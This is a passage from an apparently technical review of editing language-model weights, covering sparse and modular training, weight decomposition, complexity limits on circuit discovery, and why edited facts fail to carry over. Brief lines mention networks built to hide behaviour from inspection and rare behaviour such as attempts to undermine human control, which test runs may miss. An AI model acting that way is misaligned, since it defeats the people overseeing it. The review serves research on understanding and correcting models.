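In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested weights without first pruning the model to a circuit. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when that weight matters, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. They found a reliable rule for 15 percent of the nonzero weights they sampled from the OpenAI model. In a pair of models with the same architecture, they found one for 9.6 percent of weights in the sparse model and 1.5 percent in the dense one. Sparse training helps, but even in the best model, they found no reliable rule for most of the nonzero weights they sampled.

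Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, and they doubt that sparse models will ever match the best dense ones. When they made a model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, it became better at predicting code and its circuits became smaller. However, they couldn't keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge and the extra computation as substantial.

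Part of that penalty comes from hardware and training problems rather than from separating features. Ordinary chips are built for dense matrices and run little faster when zeros are scattered through them, and many neurons in these models stopped responding during training, which wasted computation. The models can also store more than their number of nonzero weights suggests, because the positions of those weights carry information too. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, recording the position of each nonzero weight takes about 11 bits, several times what trained models typically store per parameter.

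*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a more hopeful trend for a related technique, which limits how many neurons are active at once instead of how many weights are nonzero. Across 35 combinations of MLP width M and number of active neurons K, the loss roughly followed

loss = c · M^α · K^β

Under this formula, a wider layer can make up for fewer active neurons, so the paper suggests that very sparse transformers may not have to perform worse. But the models were small, and sparse activity doesn't guarantee that editing a shared weight will affect only one feature.

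### Deciding in advance where knowledge goes

Keeping whole subjects apart is much easier than keeping neurons apart. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to control which part of a network learns from which data. The method masks some gradients during training so that chosen examples update only chosen weights.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a version of this to confine knowledge of biology to a small part of a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Text that a classifier labelled as biology could update only a reserved set of neurons and attention heads. They switched this reserved part off for some of the text labelled as other subjects, so that the rest of the model learned to work without it. Unlabelled text could update the whole model. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

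This deletion is a weight edit. It made the model much worse at predicting text about biology but left most of its other knowledge intact. The arrangement slowed the model's learning of general knowledge by 6 percent. The biology knowledge was gone, because the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn it, about as many as a model that had never seen the biology articles. A model that had been made to forget biology after ordinary training needed only 13 million.

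In tests on stories in two languages, the method also worked when some text in the language to be removed was unlabelled. This text still mostly updated the reserved weights, and the amount that leaked into the rest of the network fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, took this much further. They added a small module of extra neurons to every MLP layer for each subject they wanted to isolate, such as virology or nuclear physics. Deleting a subject's modules left a model that performed almost as if it had never trained on that subject. At all seven sizes they tested, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. Measured by how much training an ordinary model would need to do equally well, the gap between retained and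 removed knowledge widened with scale. In absolute terms, larger models were still better at the removed subject than smaller ones.

So broad subjects can be separated with little loss, and the loss shows no sign of growing with model size. Separation may not even require someone to choose the subjects. *EMO*, a model from the research institute Ai2 (2026), divides its MLP layers into many experts, whose grouping emerges from the data. On a given task, 12.5 percent of the experts perform nearly as well as the full model. The model can therefore do a task without most of its experts, but changing the experts that task uses might still affect other tasks.

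Separation may not require training from scratch either. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move hazardous knowledge within an existing mixture-of-experts model. The method freezes the shared weights and lets hazardous text update only a few designated experts. General text has to pass through the other experts, which are meant to lose their hazardous knowledge gradually because nothing reinforces it.

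Modules like these are much more useful for deleting a model's knowledge of virology than for correcting one fact about one virus. Nothing in the training keeps the facts inside a module apart, so they may be as tangled as in any other network.

### Does finding a feature tell an editor where to edit?

Most existing networks were not trained to be separable, so an editor has to find the relevant parts afterward. ROME's developers chose which layers to edit partly by restoring activations to see where the model recalls a fact. In an early test of this approach, *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether the search identifies the best MLP layer to edit. It gave no useful guidance for replacing one fact with another. In one of the other editing problems they tried, the search results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer predicted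 success far better.

This is probably because an edited layer can override the others, as Gupta and colleagues found after long series of edits. So a successful edit doesn't show where the model stored the old fact. A whole layer is also a very coarse location, and researchers have since looked for smaller parts.

*Sparse autoencoders* split up the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

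h ≈ Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

Most of the zᵢ are zero for any given input, and ideally each direction dᵢ corresponds to one feature. This method has uncovered many recognizable features, but the reconstruction loses a lot of information. When researchers replaced the activations in a single layer of GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million directions, the model performed only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. The features also depend on the size of the dictionary, since a larger one may split a general feature into several narrow ones. The dictionary also doesn't show which weights create or use a feature, which an editor needs to know.

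*Parameter decomposition* splits up the weights instead. It writes each matrix as a sum of simple components,

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

As in singular value decomposition, each component reads from one direction, v_c, and writes to another, u_c. But there can be more components than the matrix has dimensions, so these methods can in principle separate calculations that are in superposition. Many sets of components add up to the same matrix, and the methods look for one in which each input needs only a few components.

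The first such method, attribution-based decomposition, worked only on toy models. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) call it impractical because it takes too much computation and is too sensitive to its settings. Their method tests whether components are necessary by removing random combinations of them, and it handled slightly larger models. In April 2026, a further version decomposed a complete language model for the first time (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*). That model had four layers and 67 million parameters.

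This version searches for the combination of supposedly unneeded components whose removal damages the output most. This guards against errors from components that cancel each other out. Removing two such components together may change nothing, even though removing either one alone would ruin the output, so a method that only removes both would wrongly classify them as unneeded.

The decomposition uses about 10,000 components, and an average of 205 matter at any one token. With only those switched on, the model performs as well as the original did after about a tenth of its training. A short search for harmful removals finds some that do moderate damage, but a longer search finds some that destroy the output entirely. The separation is therefore useful but far from complete.

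Bushnaq and colleagues then used one component to edit the model by hand. It belongs to the same kind of matrix that ROME edits, and responds almost only to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They kept its reading direction v and replaced its writing direction u with one that promotes the letter "o":

W′ = W + (u_new − u)vᵀ

The model then completed emoticons as surprised faces. This is a rank-one edit like ROME's, but its detector comes from decomposing the model rather than from a formula applied to one key. The edit caused some unwanted changes elsewhere. A LoRA update to the same matrix, trained on 947 examples, made the same change with fewer side effects, so at least some of the damage from the hand edit came from the method rather than the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked an easy case and used the first editing technique they tried.

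In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) extended weight decomposition to larger models by tying each component to a feature of the activations. They also trained the components to reproduce the output of the matrix instead of the output of the whole model. This let them decompose all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small, and single matrices in models of up to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen-3-8B, they removed the components most closely linked to a chosen feature and measured how much that feature changed relative to all the others. This ratio was 6.7 times higher than when they removed random components. With the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, the ratio was no higher than for random components, although that method was designed for whole models and may need different settings here.

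Finding the right component therefore helps an editor, unlike the choice of a layer. The edits were still not very clean. The ratio was only 0.053, so the other features changed about 19 times as much as the target, presumably because there were so many of them. The test also measured features at the output of one matrix, not the model's behaviour. Nobody has yet taken apart every layer of a model with billions of parameters this way, and how much computation the search requires in the worst case is a separate problem.

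### What compactness costs

Even perfect knowledge of the features would not always allow a clean edit. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published by Anthropic interpretability researchers in Transformer Circuits Thread, examines a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Each of the 4,096 tokens in its vocabulary directly raises or lowers the score of every possible next token, which makes about 16.8 million direct effects. These effects all pass through a residual stream with only 256 entries, so the matrices that produce them have about a million entries each, too few to set every effect independently.

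One of the strongest effects of the token "IN" is to promote "utions", which never follows it in the training data, so the connection can only do harm. It presumably survived training because removing it would disturb more useful connections that share the same weights, and anyone editing the weights would face the same problem.

Written out in full, the model has about 331 million such connections, including those along the other routes through the network. The researchers could remove the least effective 70 percent with almost no loss of accuracy, and 85 percent with a modest loss. That still leaves between 50 and 100 million connections, roughly 17 to 34 times the number of parameters. If each needed its own weight, the network would have to be many times larger. The estimate depends on how the network is divided into features, and the researchers expect a better division to need fewer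 connections. Connections that follow a simple rule would also take less space.

Compact computation probably requires this kind of sharing, so an editor who wants to eliminate it has to add parameters or give something up. Gao and colleagues likewise suspect that a small amount of superposition may be fundamentally advantageous, since concepts in their sparse models were still spread over several neurons.

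Modular training largely avoids mixing broad subjects, with little downside, in models of up to 5 billion parameters, so in ordinary models this mixing is a limit of the network. Entanglement that appears only because the weights are analyzed along the wrong directions is a limit of the method, and better decomposition should remove it. It is not yet known how much of the entanglement in large models is of this second kind, because current decompositions lose too much of the model's performance to measure it.

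The skull networks suggest that a network can be both tidy and compact when what it stores has a regular structure. The bred network stores the skull's symmetry once and uses it for both halves, which saves space. The same should hold for anything in a language model that follows a general rule, such as arithmetic, so fracture there would be a fault of training. Millions of unrelated facts share no rule that could be stored once, and a matrix holds more of them when their keys overlap, so they are likely to stay tangled however the model is trained.

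## Is finding the right edit too hard to compute?

Even if a clean edit exists, an editor has to find it. A network with a billion weights has far too many possible settings to try one by one. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, the study of how much work a problem requires, is true, then no fast method can find the right weights for every network. It is less clear how much this matters for real networks.

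### Fitting three neurons

A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast method, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

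In 1988, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training is NP-hard even for a network with three neurons. Two hidden neurons receive the inputs, and the third receives their outputs. Each neuron outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The task is to decide whether any weights give the right output on every example in a list. This task can be hard with so few neurons because the numbers of inputs and examples can grow.

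The result also applies to editing. Suppose such a network gets 100 examples right and must be edited to get one more right without getting any of the others wrong. An algorithm that could always find such an edit quickly, or correctly report that none exists, could also train a network from scratch by adding the examples one at a time. So if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can find a good edit in every case where one exists.

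### Finding a small circuit

An editor might narrow the search by first finding the neurons responsible for a behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard this is for MLPs. "NP-complete" in the table means that a problem is NP-hard and its solutions are quick to check.

| Question about an MLP | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
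|---|---|---|
| Which small set of neurons gives the same output on its own? | NP-complete | harder still |
| Which small set of neurons changes the output if removed? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Which small set of neurons, with activations copied from another input, produces that input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Which neurons respond strongly to one group of inputs and weakly to another? | easy | unknown |
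| Which set of neurons, of any size, gives the same output but fails without one identified member? | easy | unknown |

Removing neurons is one kind of weight edit, and finding the smallest such edit that changes a single answer is NP-hard, even if the edit is allowed to change other answers.

The last question in the table is easy because its answer can include any number of useless neurons. If neurons are removed one by one, in any order, some single removal must break the output, because the full network gives the right output and the empty one does not. For a million neurons, repeatedly halving the range finds such a removal in about 20 runs. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a popular circuit-finding algorithm, which goes through components one at a time and removes each one if little changes, in effect solves this easier problem. That would explain why its circuits often contain unnecessary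 parts and fail on new inputs.

Approximate answers can be hard to compute too. For the first three questions, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of the smallest size. The same holds for algorithms that are allowed to fail occasionally. However, these results don't rule out a fast algorithm that finds a circuit twice the smallest size, which could still be useful to an editor.

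Looking only for very small circuits doesn't help much either. A million neurons contain more than 10⁵³ different sets of ten. Some NP-hard problems become manageable when the set being sought is small, because finding k items among n takes something like 2ᵏ × n steps, which would be only about a billion here. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a sufficient circuit doesn't become manageable in this way, even when the network is also shallow and has small weights. The proof needs a second assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], which is roughly that no method of this kind can find k points in a large graph that are all connected to each other (the *clique* problem).

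Newer methods get around these results by solving different problems. *CircuitLasso*, from *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), estimates which components influence which others. The computation it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of locations examined, but it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works toward automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

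### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changed

NP-hardness alone doesn't establish how slow the best method must be, so researchers have often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves three of the variables. The hypothesis is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero.

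AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes OpenAI's version on the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out smaller factors, its number of steps is

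2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. With base-2 logarithms and a constant factor of 1, it is still half of n when n is 2²⁵⁶, a 78-digit number.

The results of Blum and Rivest and of Adolfi and colleagues stand, because neither used the hypothesis. Explicit bounds on running time derived from it have lost their support. For example, the hypothesis implied that trying every set of k points was essentially the best way to find a clique of size k. Adolfi and colleagues use clique in their proofs, so that bound could have given explicit minimum times for circuit search. The hypothesis was also an argument for FPT ≠ W[1], which now has less support. But Fortnow points out that the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true.

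P versus NP remains open. Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026) that the hundreds of mathematical results OpenAI released in early October brought it no closer to a solution. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (November 2026), he still listed the problem as unsolved and predicted that the new 3-SAT algorithm would never beat the solvers people use in practice.

Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating the NP-complete circuit questions into SAT and giving them to those practical solvers. The new algorithm probably doesn't improve on this. A layer connecting 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others has a million weights, and a formula that adds up their effects would need at least about as many variables. Even with a slightly smaller exponent, an algorithm whose running time is exponential in the number of variables could then take longer than trying every subset of the 2,000 neurons. Fortnow gives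 the same reason why the algorithm doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem.

### Hard cases and ordinary ones

Companies train neural networks every day even though training is NP-hard. The proof concerns the worst case, in which the examples encode a difficult puzzle and the network is barely large enough to fit them. Adding neurons can make the problem trivial. If the inputs are binary strings, one hidden neuron can recognize one particular string, so anyone can write down the weights of a network with one hidden neuron per example. Garcia and colleagues' formula for storing facts in an MLP also requires no search, and it needs far fewer parameters.

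The difficulty also depends on which weights the editor may change. ROME's formula gives the best change to one matrix, by its own measure of damage, and most of the computation goes into inverting the matrix C. For GPT-J, this takes roughly 16,384³ (about 4 trillion) operations, which a modern graphics chip can do in seconds. If the editor can change both halves of an MLP block, the problem starts to resemble Blum and Rivest's because the function between the halves is nonlinear, so the more powerful edits may be hard to find.

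Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They cite experiments in which different methods found different circuits for the same behaviour, or circuits that didn't behave like the full model. This shows that current methods are unreliable, but a better one might work on the same networks. Editing a network also doesn't require finding the smallest circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues found the component for their emoticon edit by gradient descent, with no guarantee that their decomposition was the simplest possible.

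Worst-case difficulty doesn't show that a capable editor would fail on an ordinary trained network. But under standard assumptions, someone can use cryptography to build a network whose hidden behaviour no efficient inspection can detect.

### Predicting outputs without running the network

Someone who edits weights by reasoning has to predict what the weights will do. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, studies how well anyone can do this without running the network. ARC's *AlgZoo* treats an explanation of a trained model as an estimate of the model's loss, derived from the model's internal workings. ARC compares the estimate's error with that of *sampling* (running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results) for the same amount of computation.

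In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a contest on a simple version of the problem, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. Contestants receive the weights of a random MLP and estimate its average output when its inputs are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). They may use any method, including sampling.

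For a single neuron, a formula easily beats sampling. If the weighted sum z entering the neuron is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

average of max(0, z) = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the answer is 0.399. An average over 10,000 random inputs would typically miss it by about 0.006.

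In the first layer, z is exactly normal. In later layers it is only approximately normal, because the neurons in earlier layers have replaced negative values with zero. The approximation improves as layers get wider, and *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses it to beat sampling on wide networks. But errors carry over from each layer to the next, and ARC acknowledges that its methods break down as depth grows.

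Phase 1 was a hard test of depth. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) specified networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, with a budget of 272 billion arithmetic operations, enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of such a network. The score was the squared error, adjusted for the computation used, so lower was better. Plain sampling scored 6.47 × 10⁻⁷, according to skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026).

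*A technique census of Phase 1*, by the contestant James Henry, surveys the published entries. Methods that only passed means and variances from layer to layer got no lower than about 8.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is worse than plain sampling. Tracking more detailed statistics helped little at this depth. The gain from the organizers' own version fell from 46-fold at depth 4 to an unstable 1.3-fold at depth 32. In *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, one team reported that it had spent most of its effort on formulas, which it called "the wrong branch".

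The best published entries ran the network, but on inputs chosen to spread evenly in all directions, and they used quick calculations to skip neurons that were almost always off. In Henry's update to the census, an entry by Team Puffi scored 0.91 × 10⁻⁷, about seven times better than plain sampling. The entry also used formulas to correct the sampled result partway through the network, which reduced the error by about 18 percent. Many high-ranking contestants published nothing, so better methods may exist. The organizers removed two entries with extremely low scores that no published technique could explain.

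The formulas failed more because errors accumulated than because means and covariances contain too little information. One contestant calculated that the same approach would score 0.55 × 10⁻⁷ if it had the true means and covariances at every layer, which is better than Team Puffi's entry. So a more accurate way of passing these statistics from layer to layer could still make formulas competitive. Formulas already did better in Phase 2, which used wider and shallower networks. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry that gave formulas 75 percent of the weight and sampling 25 percent, and had about a quarter less error than the baseline.

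### From random to trained weights

Random networks contain no learned knowledge to edit, and the same formulas do much worse on trained ones. In *The Weights Already Know*, Henry (2026) trained 1,569 MLPs, including networks with the Phase 1 dimensions. The formulas were accurate to within a few percent through all 32 layers on random weights, but their error exceeded 80 percent by the middle of the network on trained weights. The formulas assume the weights are unrelated to each other, but training creates relationships between them.

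Refitting a correction on the trained networks reduced the error in the middle layers by a factor of 7 to 12, but the correction failed on half-trained networks that weren't used to fit it. Some coarse properties were much easier to read from the weights. In all 240 networks that had learned to sort inputs into C classes, the first weight matrix had exactly C − 1 significant dimensions, so the weights alone were enough to determine the number of classes. These were small networks on simple tasks, and knowing the number of classes is far from enough to determine which weights to change.

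ARC hopes to start from random weights and update its estimates at each step of training. Wu and colleagues think that estimates for trained networks will probably require this training history. Most editors have only the final weights, so they may lack information that ARC's approach needs. ARC also reports that good estimates are difficult to get even for tiny trained models, such as those in AlgZoo, which have fewer than 1,500 parameters.

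Most editors, though, can run the network, and they need to predict only what an edit changes. For an edit to one matrix, they can calculate the change at that layer exactly, then use test runs to see how it affects later layers. Test runs are much less useful for behaviour that appears only in rare situations, such as an attempt to undermine human control. ARC wants to predict outputs from weights mainly because of behaviour like this. An editor trying to remove it might never trigger it in test runs, and so couldn't tell from them whether the edit had worked.

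## Why do edited facts fail to change what follows from them?

An edit can produce exactly the requested answer and still leave the model contradicting itself. Suppose someone edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model should then say that the tower is in Italy, and its directions to the tower from Berlin should lead to Rome. It should also stop listing the tower among the sights of Paris, though it's less clear what it should say is there instead. Edited models often get even the country wrong, although that question has a clear answer.

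### Ripple effects and chains of facts

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called the changes that should follow from an edit its *ripple effects* and built six kinds of test for them. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should also name Prince as that person's sibling. Its answer to a question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, should change too, but its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same. The researchers counted only successful edits and only questions about related facts the model already knew.

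Three editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT, scored between 38 and 66 percent on average. They did well on questions that used another name for the same subject, and much worse on questions about logical consequences. With ROME on GPT-J, the score for logical consequences was 54 percent for edits about randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 percent for edits about popular subjects, which have more facts connected to them.

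Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", beat ROME by 29 points on a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. So the model could often work out the consequences of a fact it read in the prompt, but not when the same fact was edited into its weights. The edits did affect related questions, though. In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to this model, only about a fifth of the answers were the old ones. The rest were evasive, wrong or unrelated to the question.

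*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains of facts. If an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the model should also change its answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" After ROME edits, GPT-J could recall every separate fact in the chain in 85 percent of cases but answered only 7.4 percent of the chained questions, or 19.9 percent when it wrote out its reasoning. Some of this weakness was there before the edits, since the original GPT-J could recall all the facts and still answered only 40.5 percent of the chained questions.

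Newer editing methods have the same problem. In tests by Ren and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave most of the new answers after a long series of AlphaEdit edits, but it scored only 8.6 percent on portability. The reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 7.6 percent, up from 4.4 percent before any edits. With retrieval, which leaves the weights unchanged, that model scored 45 percent and so still missed more than half of the portability questions.

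Reasoning at length doesn't reliably help. Ren and colleagues describe cases in which an edited reasoning model produced the right next token but then returned to the outdated fact as it reasoned. Sometimes it invented a plausible explanation to reconcile the old and new facts.

### Facts that work in one direction

A model that ROME has edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome probably won't name it when asked which famous tower stands in Rome. ROME's detector responds to the key for "Eiffel Tower", and this question produces keys that hardly overlap with that one. Making the detector less selective would be a poor remedy, because its selectivity also protects facts about other towers.

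Ordinary training has this problem too. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 rewordings of each. The model gave the right name 96.7 percent of the time when asked about the description, but gave the right description only 0.1 percent of the time when asked about the name. Models can easily reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, so they are able to treat the two sentences as equivalent.

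*Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduced BAKE, a benchmark that tests edits in both directions. For example, after an edit that makes Paris the capital of England, the model should answer "Paris" when asked for England's capital. In an updated version of the work, Llama 3 recalled 98 percent of edits made with AlphaEdit in the original direction and 0.9 percent in reverse. A method that puts the new fact in the prompt reached 52 percent in reverse.

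An editor can get around the problem by making a second edit for the reverse direction. The clearest demonstration comes from diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words anywhere in a text and can use the words on both sides. A left-to-right model computes its vector for "Eiffel Tower" before processing the rest of the sentence. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, found that a diffusion model starts from whichever name is visible and mixes in the question's wording in its first attention layer, so the key depends on both the wording and the direction of the question. They made BAKE edits in three ways and measured success on reverse questions.

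| Edit | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| Original direction only | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Both directions | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Both directions, fitted to many partly hidden versions of the statement | 63.2% | 83.6% |

The first row shows how often the models already preferred the new answer. In LLaDA, a reverse question triggered only 8 percent of an edit made in the original direction, but 56 percent once the editor added the reverse direction. Questions about other subjects triggered about 3 percent, and fitting the edit to many versions of the statement did not raise that figure. The reverse answer is therefore missing largely because of the editing method, at least in these models.

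A network trained differently might not need the second edit. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 206 million parameters on the relations within 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, they left out the father and mother relations, which a model could infer from the others. All the models learned the training facts perfectly. Some of those trained with more weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, could also infer the missing relations almost perfectly, but none trained with little weight decay could do so reliably.

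The successful models appeared to represent each relation as a matrix M that links the vectors for two people, s and o:

score = sᵀMo

The score is high if the relation holds. Transposing M swaps the two people, so the matrix for "husband" also contains the information for "wife". Multiplying two matrices combines their relations, so multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gives "father".

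Kim and colleagues then replaced a woman's husband with a different man by briefly fine-tuning one MLP matrix, both in models that could infer reverse facts and in models that couldn't. Both groups learned the new fact. In the first group, the change carried over to the husband's wife and to the children's father, but in the second it almost never did. The architecture, training facts and editing method were the same, so the failure to carry over was a limit of the network. Family trees are unusually regular, however, and nobody has shown that large language models can learn most of their knowledge the way the first group did.

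Other changes to training also help. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forward and backward, keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) suggests a deeper cause, which is that models represent concepts inconsistently and entangle them with each other. It describes designs that could avoid this, but researchers must specify in advance where the concepts are.

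### A second step that comes too late

Some questions require the model to work out something else before it can use the edited fact. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Models identify John Lennon in their early layers and try to look up his spouse only in later ones, which may come after the layers that hold the answer.

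Edits usually change early or middle layers, which is a problem when the model doesn't need the edited fact until a later layer. For example, if a question asks which city Gustave Eiffel's most famous tower stands in, the model has to identify the tower before it can use the edited fact about its location. If it identifies the tower in layer 12 and the edit is in layer 5, the edit comes too early to help.

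In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) made ROME edits at different depths in GPT-J and found that no single layer worked well both for questions that needed the edited fact first and for those that needed it second. When the fact was needed first, an edit in layer 5 led to the right answer 28.3 percent of the time, compared with 3.3 percent for layer 20. When it was needed second, the rates were 3.9 percent for layer 5 and 10 percent for layer 20.

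They then put copies of the same edit in six layers between 5 and 20. Accuracy rose to 39.8 percent on questions that needed the edited fact in the second reasoning step, which were the questions the copies were meant to help with. It fell slightly, to 23.3 percent, on questions that needed the fact in the first step.

A model can also get around the problem by writing out its reasoning steps, because it starts again at its first layer for every new token. Once it has written "Eiffel Tower", even an edit to an early layer can take effect. *EngramEdit* (2026) describes a method that edits entries in a memory triggered by short sequences of words. On 3,000 MQuAKE cases, step-by-step reasoning improved this method's results for chains of two, three and four facts, but it lowered the accuracy of three other methods at every length. Whether writing out the steps helps therefore depends on how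 the editing method stores the fact.

### The price of editing every copy

On a separate test, editing six layers instead of one cut the share of facts about nearby subjects that survived the edit from 76 percent to 17 percent, and the model's text became very repetitive. The edited model also tended to stop at the intermediate answer. For example, after an edit that changed which building is the tallest, the model might name the building when asked what country the tallest building is in. The intermediate answer displaced the right answer in 56 percent of the cases where the right answer would otherwise have come first, compared with 3 percent in the unedited model.

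Much of this damage may be avoidable. He and colleagues calculated each copy separately on the original model, made each strong enough to produce the new answer alone, and then installed all six, so their combined effect was probably far stronger than necessary. An editor could calculate the copies jointly, so that each supplies only what the others don't, or make each copy respond only when the model needs the fact at that depth. Nobody has shown how well either approach would work.

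A model can also still recall the old fact after an edit. He and colleagues found that the original answer remained among the model's ten most probable answers in 46 percent of cases. This could help explain why reasoning models drift back to it. A more thorough editor would have to weaken the old answer at every layer where the model can still recall it.

Even then, some consequences may need their own edits, because the model may have memorized "The Eiffel Tower is in France" separately from the fact that the tower is in Paris. The tests by Cohen and colleagues include roughly 15 to 21 questions per edit whose answers should change, all within two steps of the edited fact. If each answer needed its own edit, 1,000 new facts would require 15,000 to 21,000 edits. MEMIT could not handle that many, though the most durable recent editors might. A network that can infer reverse facts and chain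 facts reliably would need far fewer edits.

### When the request leaves the answer open

Better editing can make the model place the tower in Italy, but it can't determine what now stands on the old site in Paris, because the request doesn't specify whether someone moved the tower or Gustave Eiffel originally built it in Rome. Old photographs of Paris should still show the tower if someone moved it, but not if Eiffel built it in Rome. In that case, the history of the 1889 World's Fair in Paris may have to change too.

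Hase and colleagues call this the problem of many possible worlds, one of twelve problems they list with the idea of editing a model's beliefs. It affects even ordinary edits. An edit saying that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't specify whether the model should give another address or answer "I don't know." Philosophers have proposed choosing the world most similar to the real one, but they don't agree on how to measure similarity. The problem is worse for more extreme edits. An edit saying that the moon is made of cheese doesn't specify whether the Apollo astronauts brought cheese back to Earth and someone reported it as rock.

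Background beliefs affect which world seems most likely. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about ravens. If every raven anyone has seen is black and only one object in the world remains unseen, learning that this object is a green apple proves that all ravens are black. The same discovery barely supports that conclusion if billions of objects remain unseen. Two careful reasoners can therefore draw different conclusions from the same fact, and an evaluator can't call a model's conclusion irrational without knowing what else the model believes.

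A request such as "The Space Needle is in London" also leaves out the source and evidence that a person would use to decide how much to trust the claim. Some statements in editing datasets, such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck", are too vague to have definite consequences.

It is also unclear whose beliefs the edit should change. A language model learns from text by many authors who disagree, and it may imitate different authors in different contexts. If so, it has no single set of beliefs to revise, and an edit might change what it writes in the style of an encyclopedia but not a travel blog. Later training pushes chatbots toward consistent and truthful answers, but nobody knows how far this gives them beliefs of their own.

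### A test with a known right answer

Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which every edit has a known right answer. They generated a training text of 204 million tokens with 100,000 facts, based on Wikidata. Some facts made others more likely. For example, where a person studied affected their probable occupation. The researchers trained an 83-million-parameter transformer on the text, and it memorized more than 90 percent of the facts.

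They also fitted a Bayesian model, which updates probabilities by the rules of probability theory, to the same text. It estimates the probability of each school by counting sentences, and combines the schools to predict an occupation:

p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | school) · p(school)

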